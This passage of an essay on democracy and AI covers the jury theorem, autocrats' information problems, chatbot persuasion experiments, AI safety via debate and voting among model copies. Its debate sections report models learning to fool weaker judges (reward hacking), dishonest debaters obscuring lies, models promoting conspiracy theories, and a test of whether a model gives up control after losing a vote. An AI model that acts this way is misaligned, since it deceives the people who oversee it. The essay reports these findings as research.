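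But growth alone does not guarantee this. If it doubled the value of office, the losers' income and the damage from fighting, losers would have no more reason to accept defeat than before. For growth to make them more willing to accept defeat, they would have to care less about extra income as they became richer, or have proportionally more to lose from a fight. They would also have to trust the winners to keep sharing the gains, which is hard if a single term could give the winners a permanent lead. Some of what parties fight over, such as religion, national identity and the power to command, also doesn't become more plentiful as the economy grows.

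## Open debate as a way to find and correct errors

Elections decide who governs, but people still have to work out whether a policy is any good. Open debate may help in two ways. A large group may find the right answer more often than a small one, and people who are free to criticise may notice mistakes and get them reversed, even if nobody knew the right answer at first. These two claims depend on different assumptions, and AI affects them differently.

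### Many heads and one adviser

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the first claim a precise form in 1785. Suppose voters choose between two options, each has a better than 50% chance of picking the better one, and they make their mistakes independently. Condorcet's jury theorem states that a majority is then right more often than a single voter, and that its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 55% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is right 99.9% of the time. But if each voter is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 16% of the time, and a larger electorate does even worse.

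The result depends heavily on voters judging independently. Suppose all 101 voters ask the same AI adviser, which is right 80% of the time, and vote as it recommends. Each voter's accuracy rises from 55% to 80%, but the majority's falls from 84% to 80%, because everyone now makes the same mistakes. If only ten voters follow the adviser and the rest judge for themselves, the majority's accuracy rises to about 87%. With 20 followers it is 82%, and with 40 it is almost exactly the adviser's 80%, because the other 61 voters can almost never outvote the bloc.

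An adviser that was right 99% of the time would do better than any of these electorates. Goldstein and Salib accept that this weakens the first claim. They expect technology to make individual predictions very accurate, in which case voting would add little. Their concession matters most for questions of fact, such as whether a dam will hold, because the jury theorem assumes that there is a right answer. How much a country should spend on dams depends partly on what its people want.

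In 2004, the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page gave another argument for involving many people, this time in finding solutions rather than voting on them. In their model, each person uses their own methods to improve a solution until they get stuck, and then someone else continues from there. Hong and Page proved that a team picked at random from a large pool outperforms a team of the best individuals if everyone gets stuck somewhere, but some other kind of person can always make progress from that point. In a large enough pool, the best individuals are all copies of the single best type, so they get stuck in the same places.

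The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem is close to trivial, because ten copies of one person are no better than that person alone, and a team with someone for every obstacle will get past every obstacle. Her criticism is convincing for human teams, since a country's best engineers are not copies of one another. But if everyone consults the same AI model, the assumption about copies becomes fairly realistic. A million users would share the model's blind spots, and someone less able who thought differently might notice what they all missed.

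### Noticing and undoing mistakes

John Stuart Mill made the classic case for free criticism in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that a forbidden opinion may be true, or may contain part of the truth, and that even a false one forces people to remember why they believe the opposite. Karl Popper applied similar reasoning to government in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He thought philosophers should stop asking who should rule and ask instead how to keep bad or incompetent rulers from doing too much damage.

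This second claim requires less of voters. Critics of democracy often point out that people have little reason to study policy, because one vote almost never decides an election. Goldstein and Salib reply that voters only have to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out, which they can do without recognising the best policy in advance. But the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels found that Americans have punished presidents for droughts and floods. Journalists and opposition parties can help voters tell bad luck from bad government, though both also have reasons to mislead them.

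A calculation with invented numbers shows how much correction can matter. If a good policy has a 10% chance of turning bad each year, perhaps because circumstances change, and the government has a 50% chance of repairing a bad one each year, the country has a bad policy 10/(10 + 50), or about 17%, of the time, by the same reasoning as for the long-run share of democracies. If the government bans criticism and the chance of repair falls to 5%, the figure rises to 67%. Better forecasting could make up for this, but only if it cut the rate of new mistakes from 10% a year to 1%.

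Goldstein and Salib think the second claim will become stronger in the far future, because societies will be able to develop in more ways than before and people will be less certain which policies are good. Without regular changes of government, bad policies could last longer. People could remain uncertain even with the very accurate predictions Goldstein and Salib expect, if AI predicts familiar things well while new technology keeps raising unfamiliar questions.

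Some mistakes, such as releasing a deadly engineered virus, cannot be undone. Voting the government out afterwards would help little, so criticism has to come before the decision. That is a reason to define open debate as including a hearing before rulers decide. It also makes good forecasting more important for such decisions than the ability to change course.

### What a dictator cannot find out

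In 1958 and 1959, during China's Great Leap Forward, local officials falsely reported enormous harvests because their superiors demanded them. The state took grain from villages based on those reports. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in a private letter to Mao Zedong. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against other doubters. Tens of millions of people died in the famine. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press.

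Autocrats struggle to get accurate information because people who fear punishment hide bad news and pretend to be loyal. A harsher ruler gets more obedience but learns less about what people think or what his officials are doing. Democracies have flatterers too, but a newspaper or an opposition politician can gain by exposing what an official has hidden.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in his 2018 essay "Why Technology Favors Tyranny" that AI could remove this handicap. In the twentieth century, he wrote, nobody could process all of a country's information in one place, so systems that spread information and decisions among many people worked better. AI can process huge amounts of information centrally, and it often improves with more data. A government that ignored privacy and pooled the records of a billion people could therefore train better systems than one that respected privacy.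 *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) also lists better information processing among the ways AI could help autocrats.

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued the opposite in their 2022 essay "Spirals of Delusion". Machine learning finds patterns in data, and in an autocracy censorship and fear distort the data. A system trained on this distorted data may confirm the ruler's prejudices, and he may trust it more than he would trust a flatterer because it seems objective. His decisions then affect the data that the system learns from next.

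Which view is right depends on the kind of information. A ruler doesn't need officials to report on a wheat field that a satellite can photograph. The economist Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of light at night and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%. A dictator could use the same method to catch his own officials lying. With satellite images and AI to read them, Mao might have learned much sooner that the harvest reports were false.

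Opinions are harder to measure. Suppose 40% of people oppose a policy but only one in ten of them dares to say so. A survey will show about 4% opposition, and a larger survey will only reduce the margin of error around that wrong figure. The ruler could correct it if he knew what share of opponents stay silent, but that share changes with how much people fear him. AI might infer people's views from what they buy, watch and search for, at least until they learn to disguise that behavior too.

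Goldstein and Salib make a related distinction in their defence of markets. Computers can combine existing information, but some information doesn't exist until people face real choices, such as whether to buy something at a given price. Similarly, people may not know what they think of a policy until they have heard someone attack it. Harari's argument is therefore strongest for physical facts and for tracking individuals, while Farrell and his co-authors are more convincing about what people think and what they would accept.

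### How chatbots change minds

Democracies have their own information problem if AI can persuade voters of falsehoods. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale of 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, the models moved opinions by 9.4 points relative to a control group, and the researchers estimated that a model with the most persuasive combination of settings would move them by 15.9 points.

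The chatbots persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. A model's size mattered less than its training. With extra training for persuasion, a small, freely available model became as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a leading commercial model at the time. Restricting access to the largest models would therefore not prevent people from misusing persuasive AI.

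The most persuasive models were also less accurate. When told to focus on information, one version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the most persuasive combination of settings, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Telling a model to invent evidence made it no more persuasive, so falsehood did not seem to help. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims.

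AI can be more persuasive than expert human debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. One group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, which cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. This suggests that AI had the advantage because it got through far more material, not because it argued more skilfully than a good debater.

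The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that the effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect of the human conversations. Participants had also volunteered for long conversations about politics, which many voters would avoid. A campaign that wanted lasting influence would have to keep reaching people and holding their attention.

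### Whether truth has an advantage

Defenders of free speech often assume that truth tends to win an open argument. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, gave some support to this view. They had an AI argue with people who believed in a conspiracy theory, and belief fell by about 20% and was still reduced by that much two months later. *Science* has since issued an expression of concern about inconsistencies in the data, though the researchers say a reanalysis upholds their findings, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Their corrected analysis covers 2,044 believers.

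*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) examined why conversations with an AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In two experiments with 2,193 Americans, the researchers removed one feature of the conversations at a time. The AI remained about as effective when participants knew it was meant to change their minds, when the exchange was presented as a debate, and when the AI sent only one message. It became much less effective only when the researchers told it to persuade without facts or arguments. Conspiracy believers were apparently responding to evidence, although many psychologists had thought them almost immune to it.

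Unfortunately, people respond to false evidence too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had an AI argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The table gives the average change in belief on a 0-to-100 scale.

| AI model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
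|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Truth had no consistent advantage unless the model had instructions to stick to it. Even then, GPT-4o could mislead people somewhat by selecting facts that suggested a false conclusion. GPT-5.2 usually argued against a theory when instructed to promote it, so belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently choose whether to build models that favour the truth.

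The true side did better on other measures. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory changed their rating by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguments against a theory also cut the share of participants who said they would post in support of it by about 24 percentage points, while arguments for it raised that share by less than nine points, whichever model was used. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe.

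The researchers also had an AI correct the false claims in a second conversation, after which participants believed the theory less than they had at the start. But the researchers had told participants that the first AI misled them. Corrections may work less well in politics, where people who lie rarely admit it and each side accuses the other of lying.

People also judge advisers badly when they cannot check the answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, the first with 123 students, in which an AI gave advice on questions about science, logic and probability. When participants learned the right answer after each question, they followed an always-right adviser 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded them 48% of the time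 and the always-right one 38%.

Voters often lack feedback on the policies they choose. They may wait years to learn whether a reform has worked, and they never see what would have happened without it. Independent statistics offices, courts, researchers and newspapers provide some of the missing feedback, so they become more valuable as people rely more on AI advice. A government that took control of these sources could badly damage debate, even if it let everyone keep arguing.

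Teaching people to distrust AI can protect them from political persuasion, but it can also make their mistakes harder to correct. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes two experiments with 3,208 participants in which a general warning made people harder to persuade. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,144 Americans in which a chatbot challenged economic beliefs that most academic economists reject. The chatbot was less persuasive when people had first read that it was politically biased. A politician who feared correction could therefore tell his supporters that every chatbot was biased.

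If every side can persuade cheaply and truth has little advantage within a single conversation, much depends on which side reaches more people. Suppose a government's AI promotes a falsehood to 80% of citizens and its critics' AI argues against it to the other 20%. Given the effects in the first row of the table, average belief would move 0.8 × 13.6 − 0.2 × 12.1, or about 8.5 points, towards the falsehood. If each side reached half of the citizens, it would move by less than one point. Real citizens often hear both sides and hold firmer opinions than these participants did, so the actual shifts would probably be smaller.

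Equal access to AI might not be enough either. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that the companies that supply it could decide which positions their models will argue for. Two parties using the same model would then both depend on its maker. Competition among suppliers would reduce this danger. So would models that people can run on their own computers, though these are harder to keep truthful.

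Over longer periods, people keep encountering new evidence, which gives truth an advantage that these experiments could not measure. No chatbot can keep people believing that bread is cheap if they pay high prices for it every week. The advantage is much weaker for claims that few people can check themselves, such as those about what happened in a secret meeting or how a new virus began.

### Machines that help people agree

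AI can also help people argue with one another. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a group writes down an opinion, and the AI drafts a statement that the whole group might accept. The members criticise the draft, and the AI revises it. In a study with 5,734 participants, people preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Groups were less divided after this process, but only reading one another's opinions did not make them less divided.

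The lead over human mediators is small, but one AI could serve thousands of groups at once. Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people discuss a policy for days or weeks, might become cheap enough to use routinely. However, the study measured whether people agreed more, and a group can agree on something false. Whoever trained the mediator could also push thousands of groups towards the same compromise without their noticing. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* notes that few researchers have tested such systems.

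### Debate behind closed doors

A ruler might try to get the benefits of debate without the danger by letting his advisers argue in private while banning public criticism. But private debate tends to shrink, because a ruler cannot easily tell an honest critic from a rival. Imperial China had officials whose duties included criticising the emperor, yet the Jiajing emperor imprisoned the official Hai Rui in 1566 for accusing him of neglecting the country. Lenin's Bolsheviks could in principle argue freely until the party decided, and then everyone had to obey. The party banned organised factions in 1921, and under Stalin members could be killed for disagreeing.

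Some limited public criticism can survive under such a ruler. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors often left harsh criticism of the government online but deleted posts that might bring people together to act. The government could thus learn about corrupt officials and failing services while making it harder for people to organise.

AI advisers could make private debate more useful. A ruler could order an AI to attack all his plans, and it would have no career to protect and, if it had no goals of its own, no wish to replace him. He could also have several AI systems argue against one another. An autocrat who wanted honest advice could probably get more of it than any of his predecessors. But the people training the AI would still fear him, and they might make it agreeable. It would also lack the facts and objections that only come out when ordinary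 people can speak safely. Mill thought people needed to hear the case against their opinions from those who believed it, not just from their own teachers.

Better advice would not make a ruler act on it. Mao had already received reports of hunger in several provinces when Peng wrote his letter. Some policies that harm the country help a ruler stay in power, so he has no wish to correct them. If the ruler himself is the problem, his advisers have no lawful way to remove him.

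## How groups of AI systems decide: debate, voting and command

A ruler who has several AI systems debate his plans assumes that debate improves their advice. An organisation made up largely of AIs would also have to choose whether its members debate, vote or obey one of their number. Humans debate and vote because they want different things, know different things and make mistakes in reasoning. How far these reasons apply to AIs depends mostly on how alike the AIs are.

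### What copies of one model could disagree about

Suppose a thousand copies of a model all have the goal of curing a disease. Przeworski says the purpose of elections is to let people take turns in power, but these copies don't need them because none gains by being in charge. Command would probably suit the copies better than politics, because one whose plan loses can carry out the winning plan, and the group can put one copy in command with little risk that it will abuse the position.

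Identical copies of an AI system do not always have the same goal. If each copy serves its own user, the copies working for two farmers in a dispute over water have opposed goals, even if their code and instructions are identical. Copies that keep learning from different experiences may also develop different goals. Perfect agreement among copies could be more dangerous to humans than conflict, because if their shared goal were harmful, no copy would have a reason to expose the others.

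Copies of an AI start with the same knowledge but learn different things as they work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that after ten interactions, the pictures of the situation held by AIs in a group overlap by only 34%. The copies therefore have a reason to report to one another, although their reports leave things out. A commander could collect these reports without holding a vote.

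AI systems with the same goals and information can still make mistakes. Language models choose their words partly at random, so copies of the same model can answer a question differently, and voting can cancel out some of their mistakes. Suppose each copy has a 60% chance of answering a question with two possible answers correctly, independently of the others. A majority of five copies would then be right 68% of the time. But voting cannot correct mistakes that every copy makes, just as it could not when all the voters followed the same AI adviser.

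### Debate before a weaker judge

Debate between AIs may also help people evaluate work they could not do themselves. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AIs on a zero-sum game in which two of them answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human then decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The same model can play both sides, in which case the game gives two copies a conflict of interest they would otherwise lack.

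In one example, two debaters advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no argument left that could change the judge's mind. The judge hears only the tiny part of the relevant information that two strong opponents thought decisive.

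The argument that honesty wins debates depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If it is, a debater who lies to the judge will lose to a capable opponent who exposes the lie. When both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can, neither gains by switching to lies, so honesty is an equilibrium.

A debate can also settle questions much too large for the judge to answer alone. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million. Bob thinks she is wrong, so she has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is also wrong, and Bob picks it. After about 20 halvings, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. In complexity theory, a judge limited to quick calculations can check answers to problems in the class NP alone. With two perfect debaters,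 the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that researchers believe to be much larger and that includes perfect play in many board games.

Irving and colleagues tried a simple version of debate with pictures of handwritten digits. A program that saw six random pixels of each picture identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the program picked the honest debater's digit 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater did not have to name its false digit in advance. The debaters could not lie about the pixels, although debaters can lie about most things. Irving and colleagues also worried that human judges might believe whatever they want to hear.

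A dishonest debater can also make an argument too tangled to refute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how the debater can split a simple claim into parts so difficult that neither side can find the false one. The opponent may know that there is a mistake somewhere but be unable to show the judge where it is. In 2020, the researcher Beth Barnes reported experiments in which this happened.

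Their solution has Bob give each part of Alice's argument a probability of being true, instead of finding the false part. Alice then has to choose a probability she thinks is wrong, say whether it is too high or too low, and defend her choice in the next round. If neither of them can locate the mistake, Alice cannot show that Bob's doubts are misplaced, and she loses. However, she can also lose with a correct argument if it depends on every part being exactly right. The original proof contained an error, which three of the researchers have since corrected by redefining how stable an argument has to be.

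*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler procedure for the same kind of problem. Suppose the judge will accept a claim if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so she is lying about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob can pick one of her supporting papers at random and has at least a one in four chance (1/6 divided by 2/3) of exposing a lie. But if Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, lying about just one would be enough to create a false majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules therefore let him win by showing that her case is too sensitive to small errors.

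Real arguments have several layers, because whether a paper is sound depends on further claims. With three layers and a one in four chance at each, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie in each debate, so about 190 repetitions give him a 95% chance of catching one. Checking every part could take nearly a million steps if each claim had 99 parts. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues could not guarantee. Li and colleagues prove that no procedure can do substantially better on these problems if it can use human judgement only to get verdicts.

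These proofs show what ideal debaters could achieve, but an AI first has to learn to debate well. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should therefore be central to any theory of how humans can supervise stronger AIs.

### Whether real judges benefit

In early experiments, the debaters had information that the judge did not. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) extended the tests to tasks such as mathematics, where the judge could see everything, and found mixed results. Some of the earlier benefit probably came from debaters quoting the hidden text.

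*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps. One AI solved a programming or logic problem, another criticised the solution, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the criticisms instead of just repeating them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the two conditions are plausible and apply equally well to a minister listening to experts.

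Human judges may benefit more from debate than weak AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology before and after reading a debate between AIs. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not much better than guessing, while hearing a single AI argue for one answer did not help. They started below 50% because the researchers arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the subject, and the debates corrected some of these beliefs. When groups of human judges used weighted voting, accuracy reached 65.3%. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

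Debate may be most useful for training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics with a weaker model as its judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its scores rose while its answers got worse. When the same model also played a critic, rewarded for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and peak accuracy was 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training with the correct answers gave 77.3%.

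But the critic also learned to fool the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate. Since the model could solve more than half of the problems, the critic must have defeated many correct solutions, so in those trials refuting a lie was no easier than refuting the truth. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, which also prevented the critic from explaining complicated points. A parliament can limit speaking time too, but most political questions lack the answer key that mathematics provides for checking whether the limit is working. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which reported encouraging results with human debaters, warned that debate might work differently on political and ethical issues.

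### Talking, voting and following a leader

Researchers have also let groups of AIs reach decisions without an outside judge. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven decision rules, mostly using three copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B, each playing a different expert. Under consensus rules, the copies talked until enough of them agreed. Under voting rules, they talked for a few rounds and then voted. Consensus was 2.8 percentage points more accurate on tests of knowledge, and voting was 13.2 points more accurate on tests of reasoning.

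The second result is weaker than it looks. Voting's largest lead was on a test about murder mysteries, where the small model failed to follow its instructions under consensus rules. Without that test, the lead is about 6.7 points, and nearly all of it comes from a reading comprehension test. Groups of the larger Llama 3 70B rarely did better than a single copy reasoning step by step. Approval voting, which lets each voter support any number of answers, failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases because the copies tended to approve every answer.

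In one of the reasoning tests, adding copies made the group slightly more accurate, while adding rounds of discussion before the vote made it slightly less accurate. Accuracy rose by 7.4 points when the copies could see one another's answers from the previous round but could not discuss them. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) similarly found that most of the benefit of working in a group came from voting. The table gives average accuracy on seven tests for groups of five copies.

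| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72% | 62% |
| Vote without discussion | 77% | 72% |
| Two rounds of discussion, then a vote | 74% | 69% |
| Five rounds of discussion, then a vote | 71% | 68% |
| Two rounds in which a leader combines the answers | 66% | 61% |

Choi and colleagues explain why discussion might not improve accuracy on average. Suppose each copy has a 60% chance of giving the right answer and shifts its belief towards whatever the others say. On average, 60% of the answers it receives will be right, so its chance of being right stays at 60%. Some groups drift towards the truth and others away from it, and these effects cancel out. But this assumes that right answers are no more convincing than wrong ones. The experimental evidence also varies by test, since the Qwen model's whole advantage from voting came from simple arithmetic.

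Right answers do seem to have an advantage in a larger set of debates. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, had three copies of a model answer multiple-choice questions and then discuss them. In 6,525 debates between copies of open models, discussion turned a wrong majority into a right one 804 times and a right majority into a wrong one 251 times, a net gain of about 8.5 percentage points. Discussion overturned about a quarter of the initially correct majorities on average in the Qwen family of models, but almost none in several other families.

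Some of the gain from discussion may come from breaking ties. In a follow-up that counted ties as wrong, copies that reconsidered their answers alone were 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than copies that talked. Most of that difference disappeared when ties earned the expected score of a random choice. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) concludes that copies do better correcting their own work alone than in unguided debate. It attributes this partly to conformity, which it traces to training that rewards models for being agreeable.

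Giving copies of an AI model different instructions does not make them independent. *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (2026) compared a group of copies told to be careful, critical or concise with a group that all had the same instructions. Before discussion, at least one member of the varied group had the right answer 70.0% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the uniform group. But after discussion, the varied group's majority was right at best 63.7% of the time, compared with 67.9% for the uniform group.

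Leaders do better when they divide up work than when they rewrite everyone's answers. Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and forms of organisation. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a group with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single AI. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than a single AI. On web search, groups of equals who shared their findings did best, gaining 9.2%. Coordinators also caught mistakes before they spread. Errors multiplied about 17-fold in groups whose members worked separately and about four-fold in groups with a coordinator.

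A country has work of all these kinds, so these results support a mixture of command, voting and independent work over any single system. But they are little help in understanding power, because the coordinators in these experiments had no interests of their own and the researchers could replace them at any time. Human institutions limit leaders mainly because leaders usually do have their own interests and are hard to replace.

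### Which governments models prefer

In *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (2025), David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave language models a questionnaire that psychologists designed in the 1940s to detect authoritarian attitudes, and asked the models for their views of current world leaders. The models generally favoured democratic values and leaders. However, they viewed authoritarian leaders more favourably when the questions were in Mandarin, and they often named authoritarian figures when asked for role models.

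The change in answers between languages suggests that the models were partly reproducing opinions common in their training text. Developers then train models further to give answers that people approve of, and a company in a democracy is unlikely to sell a chatbot that praises dictatorship. *AuAu* (2026) later introduced a benchmark for auditing authoritarian leanings in language models. Any such test has to account for wording, because small changes can alter a model's answers to survey questions.

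Instructions can change what models say without changing their choices. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) had groups of two or three models discuss 50 political and social questions. When told to seek common ground, the models strongly agreed with one another in 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the group. When they were told to test one another's positions, that share was 10% to 19%. Yet in more than 90% of cases, a model chose the same answer at the end as at the beginning, so an observer who read only the common-ground discussions could have mistaken polite agreement for a change of position.

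### Governments in simulated societies

In *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), AI characters live together in a simulated world where they need food and land to survive. Each day they choose whether to farm, trade or fight. The design follows Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who argued that people without a government would live in constant conflict until they submitted to an all-powerful ruler. The characters fought at first, then accepted a single sovereign, and peace followed, much as Hobbes predicted.

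This is weak evidence that AIs tend towards autocracy. The researchers gave the characters a strong drive to survive and a world in which fighting could benefit them, and language models are trained on a great deal of Hobbes and discussion of him. In Project Sid, a 2024 simulation by the company Altera in the game Minecraft, the characters instead had a constitution and voted on changes to their tax law. Their willingness to pay tax rose or fell depending on whether the researchers had added influential characters who supported taxes or opposed them. In both simulations, much of the political outcome came from the starting rules.

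To find out whether AIs have a political tendency of their own, researchers would have to vary a simulation's rules, instructions and models and see whether the same kind of government kept appearing. To count as an attractor, that government would also have to survive disturbances, such as the loss of its leader. A simulation that ends when peace arrives cannot test whether it would.

### What agreement among AIs is worth

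Groups of AIs often converge. Qian cites research in which networks of language models moved towards shared opinions and developed shared biases that no single member had at the start. Their agreement is therefore poor evidence that they are right. In the earlier example of a model that is right 60% of the time, a unanimous answer from five copies would be right 88% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but only 60% if they all made the same mistakes.

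Discussion can make this worse. When Carro and colleagues had several copies of one model judge a debate together, judges in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. A government that relied on AI advisers would therefore have good reason to use models from different developers and to record each model's answer before they talked, as some courts and committees do with their members.

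A model's stated preference for democracy is similarly weak evidence of how it would behave with power. Some politicians who praise elections later refuse to leave office. Researchers could test a model better by giving it control of something it needs for its task, having it lose a vote, and seeing whether it hands over control. They would have to repeat the test with different instructions and higher stakes, and a good result would mean little if the model could tell it was being tested.

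## Enhanced humans and equal citizenship

A democracy gives each voter one vote, even though human voters differ from one another far more than copies of an AI model do. A common justification is that adults are roughly equal in the capacities that matter for governing. Some people are cleverer or better informed than others, but nearly everyone can follow the main choices, and nobody is so much wiser that the rest ought to obey them. This justification would be hard to defend if technology made some people far more capable than anyone alive today.

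### Who counts as competent

The philosopher Daniel Wikler examined this possibility in a chapter of the 2009 book *Human Enhancement*. He does not assume that people are equally intelligent, and notes that egalitarians claim only that all competent adults should have the same civic status (Bostrom and Savulescu, *Human Enhancement Ethics*, 2009). But societies restrict the liberties of adults they judge incompetent. The law may bar people with serious mental impairments from voting, making certain financial decisions or going where they like, often to protect them.

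Wikler then considers two views of incompetence. On a relativistic view, people are incompetent if they are much less able than most others. On a threshold view, they are incompetent only if they cannot manage the tasks of ordinary life, and any ability beyond that does not affect their rights. The threshold view seems safer for ordinary people, but the majority decides how hard those tasks are. *Future Incompetence* (Hanson, 2009) quotes Wikler's observation that people with mild intellectual disabilities may manage well on certain farms but become incompetent when they move to a city, because the majority arranges city life to suit itself.

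Suppose most people were as far above today's average as the average person is above someone who is legally incompetent. They would design society around their own abilities, and people of today's normal intelligence might lose their savings or injure themselves in it. If concern for safety justifies restricting the least able today, it would also justify restricting them. Wikler asks whether the enhanced would be within their rights to do this and answers, "In a word: yes." Bostrom and Savulescu describe this as a tentative yes that applies under certain circumstances.

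*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) replies that classical liberalism lets competent people restrict incompetent people, but not enhanced people restrict normal ones. This reply works well if competence means being able to do a fixed set of tasks, such as keeping to a budget or understanding a simple contract, because someone who can do these things today could still do them if all her neighbours were enhanced.

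But the tasks that adults must manage change over time. Many workers whose employers once managed their pensions must now choose their own retirement investments. Enhanced people could make such choices much harder without meaning any harm. Suppose a society always makes its essential tasks just easy enough for 95% of adults. Suppose also that average ability is 100 among unenhanced people and 160 among enhanced people, with a standard deviation of 15 in each group.

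| Unenhanced share of adults | Ability that the tasks require | Unenhanced people who cannot manage |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75 | 5% |
| 50% | 81 | 10% |
| 20% | 90 | 25% |
| 10% | 100 | 50% |
| 5% | 121 | 92% |

In this invented example, unenhanced people are in most danger when few of them remain, which is also when helping them would cost least, for instance through simplified contracts or a trusted adviser. Some democracies have moved in this direction for people with disabilities. A 2006 United Nations convention asks governments to support disabled people in exercising their legal rights. Spain gave the vote back to about 100,000 people with intellectual disabilities in 2018, and Germany's constitutional court struck down a similar exclusion in 2019. Wikler's argument therefore starts from a kind of exclusion that some countries have ended for voting.

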